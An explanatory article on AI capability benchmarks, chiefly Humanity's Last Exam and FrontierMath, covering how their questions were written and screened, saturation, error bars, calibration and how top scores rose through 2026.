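# Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and the search for AI tests that last

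## What a hard exam for AI is meant to show

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions for AI models, covering more than a hundred academic subjects. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of the Palmyrene text on a Roman tombstone. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, built the exam with Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. FrontierMath, which the research group Epoch AI released in November 2024, is a set of several hundred mathematics problems, many of them at research level. The makers of both wanted questions that the best models of the time would mostly get wrong.

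Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and FrontierMath are benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. Each HLE question has one short, checkable answer, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. People are mostly interested in how frontier models do, meaning the most capable models at a given date. OpenAI's o1 was a frontier model in September 2024, but two years later it ranked 88th on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard for one of the older science exams.

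### How the earlier exams wore out

MMLU, the exam that HLE's makers most wanted to replace, was itself a replacement for earlier tests. Models had matched people on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two tests of language understanding from 2018 and 2019, about a year after each came out. In response, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU, a much broader exam, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. With four options per question, guessing earns 25%. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert level at about 89.8%, using the results of strong human test-takers where they had them and educated guesses elsewhere. They thought the test would likely be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

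MMLU lasted about four years. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, lists MMLU scores of 88.0% for the older GPT-4o, 90.8% for o1 and 92.3% for o1's preview version. Many developers have since stopped quoting MMLU scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found none reported for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other recent frontier models, though a developer may also drop a test because of cost or positioning.

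GPQA, a harder test, asks "Google-proof" questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs scored 65%, while skilled people from outside the field scored only 34% even with web access. Most developers report results on the "Diamond" subset, 198 questions that expert checkers answered correctly but at most one in three non-experts did. In September 2024 o1 scored 77.3% on this subset, beating the PhD holders OpenAI had recruited for comparison. By September 2026 Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models, and its top five scores were all between 93.9% and 95.5%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", though it also credits the test with "remarkable staying power".

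*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the test allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but far from that maximum, as when every model fails nearly every question, the paper calls this stagnation, and a better generation of models may make the test useful again. A benchmark can remain unsaturated even after models outscore human experts. GPQA Diamond still separated models long after o1 passed the experts, because there was plenty of room for scores to rise above 77%.

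To check the first condition, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the standard error of that gap, a measure of how far chance alone might move it:

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n ]

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, as fractions, and n is the number of questions. The five models count as indistinguishable if the gap is smaller than 1.96 standard errors. On Vals AI's September list, the gap is 1.5 points and the limit is about 4.4. By default, Akhtar and colleagues replace n with its square root so that very large tests do not look more precise than they are, which raises the limit to about 17 points. This choice strongly affects how saturated a test looks on their graded scale, but GPQA Diamond's top five models are indistinguishable either way. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks in the study were saturated, and older benchmarks were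 saturated more often.

Answer keys contain mistakes, so the highest score attainable by answering correctly, called the noise ceiling, is usually below 100%. If the key is wrong on five questions in a hundred, a solver who gets everything right will score about 95%, and a model that scores 98% must have matched some of the key's errors. Finding the ceiling takes an audit, and few benchmarks have had a thorough one, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best score any model has reached instead.

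HLE's makers have already prepared a rolling version of the exam, HLE-Rolling, for researchers to move to once models reach the noise ceiling on the original. The original is a fixed test, whose questions stay the same after release apart from corrections. (Its count of 2,500 questions dates from April 2025; the abstract with which Phan, Gatti and colleagues first presented it gives 3,000.) A rolling test changes over time. According to the exam's official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the September 2026 version of HLE-Rolling has corrections from outside experts and replaces some easy questions with harder ones from a held-out set, which the makers had kept from the public. These changes make scores on different versions hard to compare, since 50% on one version is not the same achievement as 50% on the next.

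### Rulers and tripwires

People want two different things from a hard exam, often at once. One is a measurement that keeps telling models apart, this year's from last year's and one company's from another's. An exam can no longer do this well once several models score nearly full marks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) points out that such a saturated test is of little use for safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. Its experiments found some remaining information in the transcripts of questions that models had answered correctly. But the method sometimes underestimated new kinds of model, including the first reasoning models of early 2025, when a good measurement would have been most useful.

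The other is a tripwire, which needs to be crossed only once, at a level that someone has fixed in advance and tied to a claim about what crossing it means. The term comes from AI policy. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes how a company or regulator might name a "tripwire capability" in advance, such as the ability to spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction, and commit to extra precautions if a model turns out to have it. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six candidates.

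A related idea is the canary, which for an exam means a result named in advance as an early warning. An example is "if a model passes 80% on this test, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near", where AGI means, roughly, a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) takes the name from the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. It proposes that experts list the milestones on the way to some large change, map how they depend on each other, and watch for the ones that many others depend on.

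A hard exam can be used to measure progress or to signal that models have reached a particular ability. Saturation ruins an exam as a measure of progress, but it doesn't affect a signal set at 80%, which has already served its purpose by the time models score 95%. A signal fails when models pass the threshold without having the ability it was supposed to indicate. GPQA shows how easily a point on a scale can be mistaken for such a threshold. OpenAI claimed only that o1 was better at some problems that a PhD holder would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD holder in every respect, though "better than PhD experts" suggests a broader ability.

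### What the makers of Humanity's Last Exam promised

The call for questions went out on September 16, 2024, four days after o1 was released. BusinessWorld's *AI experts ready ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’ to stump powerful technology* quotes Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety and lead author of MMLU, as saying that o1 had "destroyed the most popular reasoning benchmarks". The Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* says existing tests had become too easy to show how far models were from expert level. Scale AI's slightly different version, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024), warns of losing the ability to tell a system that aces undergraduate exams from one that can contribute to research.

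Humanity's Last Exam was presented mainly as a measure of progress toward expert-level AI. The stated aim was to measure "how close we are", and Scale AI conceded that future systems would "eventually surpass all static benchmarks". But BusinessWorld reported that the project sought to determine *when* expert-level AI had arrived. That would require a threshold score, and the call for questions didn't name one.

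In January 2025, Phan, Gatti and colleagues wrote in the abstract of *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) that they had designed it to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". Closed-ended means that every question has a definite answer, already known to the person who set it. They were much more modest in the discussion section, where they wrote that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on questions of that type but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or AGI. They added that HLE might be the last academic exam that models need, but it was "far from the last benchmark for AI".

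A year later, the two organisations and their contributors published a version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which drops the word "final" and calls HLE "an expert-level closed-ended academic benchmark". It adds a new purpose, to hasten the move to more open-ended tests, and keeps the disclaimer about AGI. Anyone who treats a high HLE score as a sign of AGI is therefore making a claim that the exam's makers expressly declined to make. They made a narrower claim about what "high accuracy" would show, but never said what score counts as high.

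### How to read a score

A percentage score is hard to interpret without other details, such as how many attempts the model had at each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. Its score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when a separate scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts. The effect varies from test to test. On GPQA Diamond, voting over 64 attempts raised o1's score by less than one percentage point and its preview version's score by five.

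A tester can also ask each question several times and average the results, which makes the measured score more precise without changing its expected value.

A model's score also depends on the tools it can use. While revising HLE, its makers looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but incorrectly without it, then removed those whose answers were easy to find online. A score with search therefore reflects a model's ability to find answers as well as its knowledge. Search also increases the risk of contamination, the exposure of a model to a test's questions or answers, because HLE's questions have been public since 2025. Search is one part of what testers call the harness, the software around a model during a test, which includes its tools, limits, prompts and repeated calls. Scores also depend on how long a model spends reasoning. Vals AI lists Claude Opus 4.5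 at 79.6% on GPQA Diamond without extended thinking and 85.9% with it, a wider gap than the one between first and 25th place on the same list.

Then there is chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger pool that the test-setters might have used. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score s on n questions is

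SE = √[ s(1 − s) / n ]

and the 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either way. With 2,500 questions and a score of 50%, the standard error is one point and the margin about two. Scale Labs prints margins of this size beside its results, for instance 46.50 ± 2.00. On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions the same formula gives seven points either way at 50%, and about three at 95%. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA Diamond figures with its test runs and found, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86.4% against 84.8%; with a standard error of 2.6 points, that difference means nothing. The margin matters for tripwires too. A model that scores 51% on HLE has not clearly crossed a line at 50%. And the formula covers chance only. Wrong answer keys and leaked questions are extra.

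Scale Labs ranks a model below another only if their 95% intervals do not overlap, so five models with scores from 44.3% to 46.5% shared second place on its leaderboard in late 2026. Near 50%, this rule requires a gap of almost four points, which is stricter than necessary. Miller advises comparing the models question by question. Both answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so part of the noise cancels out. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, a gap of two points near 50% is about enough to tell them apart. Many published rankings would fail even this less strict test. For example, *evalci* (2026), which presents a software tool for such statistics, re-analysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

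Phan and colleagues warned that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress. About 24% of HLE's questions are multiple choice, with at least five options each, so blind guessing on those alone could score up to 4.8% on the whole exam. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, below the guessing rate, because the makers had removed questions that the models of the day could answer.

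## How the questions were written and filtered

Humanity's Last Exam began as a competition with $500,000 in prizes. Phan and colleagues offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone whose question was accepted could be a co-author of the paper. The paper lists contributors in order of how many questions they had accepted, which gave people a reason to submit many. Most contributors were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries.

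Each submission consisted of a question, a short answer and a written solution. The question had to be original and hard to look up, with a single answer that experts in the field would accept. Most questions require graduate-level training, but the organisers also accepted questions that test very specific knowledge, such as local customs or a precise historical detail. Contributors could draw on their own unpublished research, so that the exam would reach beyond what is on the internet. The organisers rejected questions that asked for proofs or explanations, questions about right and wrong, and anything to do with weapons of mass destruction.

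About 41% of the finished exam is mathematics, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Biology and medicine make up 11%, computer science 10% and physics 9%. The humanities and social sciences together make up another 9%. A few questions cover chess, musicology and classical ballet.

### Getting past the models, then the reviewers

Every question went to several frontier models before any person reviewed it. These were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without an image. If the answer was a number, word or expression, the question moved on to human review only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could move on if no more than one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

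The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of them produced a question that the models failed to answer. There were probably fewer than 70,000 separate questions, since contributors could rework a question that the models had answered and try again. Phan and colleagues encouraged this when a model had reached the right answer by bad reasoning, and suggested changes such as using a different number of answer choices.

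The organisers then had the 13,000 questions read by reviewers with graduate degrees, recruited through Scale AI's Outlier platform. In the first round, one to three reviewers scored each question from 0 to 5 and wrote comments to help the contributor improve it. The standard was graduate level, but a question below that could pass if the models had failed it, and the instructions allowed a handful of film and television trivia questions.

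A review took three to five minutes on average. Reviewers did not have to check an answer if that would take more than five minutes, so for many questions the contributor's solution was the only evidence that the answer was right. Later audits disputed a sizeable share of the answers.

The second round was for picking the best questions. A question could stump a model without testing any advanced knowledge, so the organisers asked the most thorough reviewers from the first round to look out for this. One category on the new scoring sheet covered "easy questions models got wrong" and questions that were hard only because they needed a calculator or a computer program, which the screening models didn't have.

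The reviews left about 6,000 candidate questions. The organisers chose 2,700 of them for the public exam and kept others private, so that they could later check whether models had become better at the public questions than at similar unpublished ones.

According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page for the exam, the public could then report errors through a "bug bounty" until March 21, 2025, and the organisers removed every question with a confirmed error. They also removed easily searchable questions and replaced some of the removed questions from a backup pool, leaving 2,500. The models' scores barely changed, so neither the faulty questions nor the searchable ones had lowered or raised them much.

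### Marking the answers

Around 14% of the questions require the model being tested to understand an image. The model writes an explanation, a final answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then compares the final answer with the answer key. It has to accept equivalent forms, such as a fraction instead of a decimal, and small differences in numerical results.

In one example from the paper, the answer key gives a formula in cosines and the model answers in cotangents. The judge works through the trigonometry and finds that the two are equal. But its instructions forbid it to solve the problem or argue for a different answer, so a correct answer gets no credit if the key is wrong. Scale Labs also warns that another judge or prompt could mark borderline answers differently.

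The stated confidence goes into a second measure, calibration error. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the questions for which it claims 70% confidence. To measure this, the testers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share it got right:

calibration error = √[ Σ (n_g / N) × (confidence_g − accuracy_g)² ]

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g, and N is the total number of answers. A model that always claims 90% confidence and is right 5% of the time has an error of 85%. The error was 89% for GPT-4o, 83% for o1 and 73% for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model. Since GPT-4o was right on only 2.7% of the questions, it must have claimed more than 80% confidence on average. The marking could exaggerate these errors, because the judge records 100% confidence when a model doesn't state its confidence.

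### A question about random walks

One public question, from a contributor at Queen Mary University of London, concerns a random process on a graph, a network of points joined by edges. The process starts on an edge whose two ends carry the labels 0 and 1. At each step it picks one of the two ends at random and moves it to a random neighbour of the other end, which stays where it is. For some graphs, the process settles into the same long-run distribution wherever it starts, with every labelled edge equally likely. The question is which of these classes contains only graphs of that kind:

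- A. all non-bipartite regular graphs
- B. all connected cubic graphs
- C. all connected graphs
- D. all connected non-bipartite graphs
- E. all connected bipartite graphs

In a regular graph every point has the same number of neighbours, and in a cubic graph that number is three. A graph is bipartite if its points fall into two groups with edges only between the groups.

The first step is to check that the labelled edges are equally likely. If the end that stays put is at a point with d neighbours, the chance of moving the other end from neighbour v to neighbour w is 1/2 × 1/d, and so is the chance of moving it back. Since each move is as likely as its reverse, an even spread over the labelled edges stays even on any graph. The word "regular" is therefore a distraction. It matters for the ordinary random walk from point to point, and someone who half remembers that result may be tempted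 to choose A or B.

The process must also be able to get from any labelled edge to any other. It can't if the graph is in separate pieces, which rules out A because it includes such graphs. It can't in a bipartite graph either, because the end labelled 0 never leaves the group of points where it began, so the process never reaches the same edge with its labels swapped. This rules out E, as well as B and C, which include bipartite graphs. A connected graph that isn't bipartite contains a loop with an odd number of edges, and going round it swaps the labels, so the answer is D.

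A graduate student who knows the subject could probably do this in a few minutes. Avoiding the trap takes some care, but this is far from research-level work.

### FrontierMath's rules

Epoch AI followed different rules for FrontierMath, which it built with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). Each problem had to be new and unpublished, and a computer had to be able to check the answer, which might be a large whole number, a matrix or an algebraic expression. The chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics had to be below 1%. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and looked for shortcuts that would let a solver skip the hard part.

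The reviewers missed some errors, and Epoch AI had to correct a large part of the set in June 2026. Before then, the set had 350 problems, 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the corrected totals as 295 and 43. Twelve problems are public, and Epoch AI normally excludes them from the scores it publishes.

Tier 1 is roughly at undergraduate level and Tier 2 at graduate level. Epoch AI called Tier 3 "research level" in 2025, but its current overview keeps "research-level" for Tier 4 and describes Tiers 1–3 as running up to what it considers an exploratory problem for an advanced graduate student. An early version, from November 2024, had 25% of its problems in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 25% in Tier 3. By February 2025 the split was 20%, 40% and 40%, so scores on the later version reflect a harder set of problems.

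Tier 4 came last, and its writers had particular models in mind. Epoch AI invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day symposium in 2025, each bringing a problem based on a technique from their own research. They were to work with colleagues in nearby fields to make the problems more resistant to current AI's problem-solving strategies. A panel judged the results, and one criterion for the prize was how long a problem was likely to remain unsolved by AI.

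According to Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, an author earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve. The participants agreed to discuss the problems only on the messaging app Signal because they feared an AI model might scan their emails and learn from them. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* places the meeting in Berkeley, California.

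A model taking the test can write and run Python code. It submits its answer as a Python function that takes no input and returns the result within 30 seconds. It gets one point if the result is right and none otherwise. Each attempt is limited to 1,000,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. At 660,000 tokens, the model has to submit whatever it has.

Epoch AI raised the budget tenfold on November 13, 2025, because more and more models were running out, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. It then retested only some of the strongest recent models. Scores from before and after that date therefore reflect different conditions, even on the same problems.

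Web search is less of a concern for FrontierMath than for Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions anyone can download. Epoch AI has allowed search in some of its runs because, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the problems are not online and looking up mathematical papers is fair.

### A polynomial of degree 19

Besiroglu and colleagues released five sample problems with their solutions. One is about polynomials of degree 19. For any such polynomial p, the points (x, y) where p(x) = p(y) form a curve that includes the line x = y. For most polynomials, the rest of the curve is a single piece that can't be split further, so the curve has two pieces. The problem asks for a p whose curve has at least three pieces, not all straight lines. The polynomial must also be odd and have real coefficients, with 1 as the coefficient of x¹⁹ and −19 as the coefficient of x. The answer to submit is p(19).

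The solution goes roughly like this:

1. Because 19 is a prime number, a theorem about polynomials of prime degree leaves only two families whose curves split into three or more pieces. Apart from shifting and rescaling, they are the power x¹⁹ and the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 19.
2. For x¹⁹ the curve splits into 19 straight lines, which the problem rules out.
3. The Chebyshev polynomial, suitably scaled, satisfies p(t + 1/t) = t¹⁹ + 1/t¹⁹. Its curve splits into one line and nine conics, ten pieces in total. With this scaling the polynomial is odd, and its first and last coefficients are 1 and −19, as required.
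4. The Chebyshev polynomials of successive degrees follow a simple rule. At x = 19 their values begin 2, 19, 359, 6802, and each value is 19 times the previous one minus the one before that.

A model could therefore submit this function:

```python
def answer():
    a, b = 2, 19
    for _ in range(18):
        a, b = b, 19*b - a
    return b
```

The function returns 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179, which nobody will guess by luck. But the function doesn't depend on step 1, which contains the deepest mathematics. A solver who remembers that Chebyshev polynomials are often the exception, and tries them without proving that there are no others, gets full credit. The reviewers tried to exclude such shortcuts, but it is hard to exclude them all when only the final answer is checked.

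### What filtering does to the first score

HLE's screening also makes its first scores hard to interpret. Suppose contributors submit 64 questions. On every attempt, a model has a 50% chance of solving each of the first 32 and no chance of solving the rest. It would average 25% on the full set.

Now suppose the exam keeps only the questions that the model misses in five separate tries. All 32 impossible questions stay. Each of the others has a (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32, chance of being kept, so on average one of them stays. The new exam has 33 questions, and the model has an even chance on just one. Its expected score is 0.5/33, or about 1.5%, although its ability hasn't changed.

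| Screening tries | Questions left, on average | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 25% |
| 1 | 48 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 40 | 10% |
| 3 | 36 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 34 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 33 | 1.5% |

More generally, if p is the chance of solving a question, which varies from one question to another, and k is the number of tries it has to survive, then

expected score after screening = average of p(1 − p)ᵏ / average of (1 − p)ᵏ

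This assumes that each try is independent of the others. But models learn from much the same text, so they may well make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, five screening models always get the same questions right and the same ones wrong. Five tries then remove no more questions than one would, leaving 48. If the models repeat their mistakes on the finished exam, they will all score zero.

A new model with the same overall ability but different blind spots would score about 17%, because it would have an even chance on 16 of those 48 questions. Anyone comparing the two results might mistake the rise from 0% to 17% for progress.

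The real exam is somewhere between these cases. The screened models scored above zero, with o1 at 8.0%, Gemini 1.5 Pro at 4.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4.1%, so some of their answers must have varied from one try to the next. But Grok 2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored only 3.0% even though it had not been on the panel. Either it shared the panel's blind spots or it was a weaker model, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

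The highest score in the first paper was 13.4%, by o3-mini on the questions without images. On the same questions, o1 scored 7.8%. The screening had used o1 to help choose the questions, and OpenAI released o3-mini only afterwards, which may explain part of the gap.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design", and attribute the remaining correct answers to randomness in how models respond. They could have retested the questions and removed any that a model now got right, but they decided against filtering so aggressively. They also say that the true floor of the models' ability on the exam remains an open question. They are less careful in the abstract, where they treat the low accuracy as showing a significant gap between models and human experts. That doesn't follow, because the questions were chosen because models had failed them, and experts would also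 score badly on questions chosen because experts had got them wrong.

Screening can also distort the calibration results. A model that claims 80% confidence on 100 questions and gets 80 of them right is perfectly calibrated. If the organisers discard those 80 and the model repeats its mistakes on the other 20, it will look severely overconfident, with 80% confidence and no correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini played no part in the screening but also had high calibration errors, which suggests that the overconfidence was real. Its size on an unfiltered set of expert questions is unknown.

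Questions with wrong answer keys get through the filter especially easily, because a model that solves one correctly counts as having failed it. As a hypothetical example, if 2% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of those got through, they would make up 1,400 of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers, or nearly 11%. The more questions with correct keys the models remove, the larger the share of faulty ones left for the human reviewers to find.

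The first FrontierMath scores are easier to interpret. Besiroglu and colleagues describe a process in which mathematicians judged the difficulty of the original problems and no panel of models decided which to include. The scores of six leading models, each below 2%, were therefore fairly direct evidence of what those models could do at the time. Tier 4 is closer to Humanity's Last Exam, because its problem writers were paid for problems that o4-mini failed. A low first score there for o4-mini, or for a closely related model, is weaker evidence of its ability than the same score in Tiers 1–3.

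### What people score

Giving people the same test is one way to find out what a low score means, but nobody has published a human baseline (the score people get under stated conditions) for Humanity's Last Exam. No single person could be expected to do well on a hundred subjects, but experts could have answered questions in their own field written by others. GPQA tested experts this way, and they scored 65%. Without such a figure for Humanity's Last Exam, a model's 40% could be above or below a typical specialist's score.

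FrontierMath has a rough human baseline from a competition that Epoch AI held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in March 2025, announced in *FrontierMath competition*. About 40 people took part. Some were undergraduates with outstanding competition records, and others had PhDs or were working towards them. They formed eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but could not ask an AI model for help.

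Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. Together they solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team got right. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, solved five of the 23 problems, or 22%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five in a preliminary run, a small sign that different companies' models tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. At least one human team had also solved each of those five.

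With only 23 problems, the margin of error on o4-mini's score is about 17 points either way, so the contest didn't show whether the model was better than the average team. The choice of problems favoured the human teams. Models know far more mathematics than any one person, and Epoch AI mainly wanted to compare reasoning, so it picked seven problems that a strong undergraduate could follow and 16 harder ones in four fields that matched the participants' backgrounds. Even so, no team had an expert in all four.

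The teams were short of time. They had less than 12 minutes per problem unless they split up and worked in parallel, and Epoch AI says a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. The model took between five and 20 minutes on each problem.

Epoch AI tried to estimate a human score for all of Tiers 1–3 from the competition result. About 70% of the competition problems came from Tier 3, compared with 40% of the full set, so it reweighted the results by tier. This gave around 30% for the average team and 52% for all the teams together, which is the basis for Epoch AI's estimate of 30% to 50%. But the same reweighting gives o4-mini about 37%, nearly twice the 19% it scored on the full set. Epoch AI suspects that the easier problems in the competition were unusually easy for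 their tier, and says it is unsure whether the method is sound. The 30% to 50% range is therefore best treated as a guess about what strong mathematicians could do in an afternoon. Epoch AI has published no human baseline for Tier 4.

### What the format leaves out

In both tests, a contributor has already found a question worth asking, made sure that it has an answer and reduced that answer to something short enough to check. FrontierMath's instructions also specify what type of answer the model should return. A researcher starts without any of this, and may spend months on a question that turns out to be badly posed or not worth answering.

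HLE's makers say that it tests structured academic problems, not open-ended research. Epoch AI concedes much the same about FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, but it had larger hopes for Tier 4, which it called a yardstick for its main interest there, "progress towards autonomous research capability". Tier 4 can show whether a model has mastered a difficult technique that a mathematician used in real research, but not whether the model would have thought of using it or known which problem to use it on.

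Neither test checks proofs. Mathematicians mainly produce arguments that other people can follow and rely on, and a correct number may come with a bad argument or none. The tests also leave out long projects. The model's million tokens cover one attempt at one problem, with no colleagues to consult and no experiment to wait for. If it uses all of them on an approach that fails, it scores zero and moves on to the next problem.

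## How fast the scores rose

When Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) came out in January 2025, its makers tested the leading models without tools. OpenAI's o1 scored highest on the full set, at 8.0%. By late November 2026, the top model on Phan and colleagues' leaderboard, which Scale AI maintains, had reached 54.8%. The leaderboard's description of its method mentions no tools, so the two scores can be compared.

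Scores with tools, such as web search, are higher and form a separate series. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model 57.2% and lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%. Two months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2.

| Model | Date | Score | Tools | Version of HLE | Run or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
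| GPT-4o | January 2025 | 2.7% | no | first release | HLE's makers |
| o1 | January 2025 | 8.0% | no | first release | HLE's makers |
| o3-mini | early 2025 | 13.4% | no | questions without images | HLE's makers |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | by late November 2026 | 46.1% | no | final 2,500 questions | Phan and colleagues |
| Top model on the leaderboard | by late November 2026 | 54.8% | no | final 2,500 questions | Phan and colleagues |
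| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.2% | yes | original exam | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 63.6% | yes | original exam | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 63.8% | yes | original exam | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 65.0% | yes | original exam | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 74.2% | yes | original exam | Anthropic |

The early scores without tools are roughly comparable with the later ones, because scores barely changed when the makers cut the exam to its final 2,500 questions. The exception is o3-mini's score, which covers only the questions without images. HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond (a refined set of 1,000 questions) are different tests, so their scores are not directly comparable with these.

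The 19-point gap between 54.8% and 74.2% may not reflect the value of tools alone, because the two scores may come from different models. One test is also not enough to establish which model is better. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra is almost eight points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on HLE but almost ten points ahead of it on FrontierMath's Tier 4.

Sixteen of the 55 models on the leaderboard score above 25%, and only one scores above 50%. Without tools, the best model misses nearly half the questions, so the exam is still useful for distinguishing between leading models.

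Calibration errors have fallen too. They ranged from 73% to 89% for GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and the leaderboard's top model now has an error of 39%. Some of that fall comes from higher accuracy alone. If a model always claims 90% confidence, its error falls from 85% to 45% as its accuracy rises from 5% to 45%. Comparing models of nearly equal accuracy removes this effect. The models in second and third place score 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%. The third-placed model's error would have been 54% if it had claimed complete certainty on every question. So some models have become much better at matching their confidence to their accuracy, while others that are just as accurate have hardly improved.

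### FrontierMath

Scores on FrontierMath have risen further in less time. In November 2024, six leading models each scored below 2%. By October 2025, the best single run had reached 29%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, as Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported.

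Tier 4 started later, on July 11, 2025. The best model then scored about 5%, according to henry's (2026) article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. All runs until then had together solved only three problems, and the models had relied on correct assumptions without properly justifying them. Six months later, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI scores, according to its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

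| Model | Date | Score | Part of the test | Version | Run or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six leading models | November 2024 | under 2% | early set | v1 | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 19% | Tiers 1–3 | v1 | Epoch AI |
| Best model so far | October 2025 | 29% | Tiers 1–3 | v1 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | first half of 2026 | 50% | Tiers 1–3 | v1 | Epoch AI |
| Best model at launch | July 2025 | about 5% | Tier 4 | v1 | henry |
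| GPT-5 Pro | second half of 2025 | 13% | Tier 4 | v1 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | January 2026 | 31% | Tier 4 | v1 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | first half of 2026 | 38% | Tier 4 | v1 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 73.2% | Tier 4 | v2 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 83.0% | Tier 4 | v2 | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.8% | Tier 4 | v2 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | Tier 4 | v2 | OpenAI |

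Models can write and run Python code on FrontierMath, so there is no separate series of scores without tools. When GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy were available only through their makers' web apps, Epoch AI typed the problems in, also let the models search the web, and marked the answers by hand. GPT-5 Pro's 13% in the table comes from a later run on Epoch AI's usual setup.

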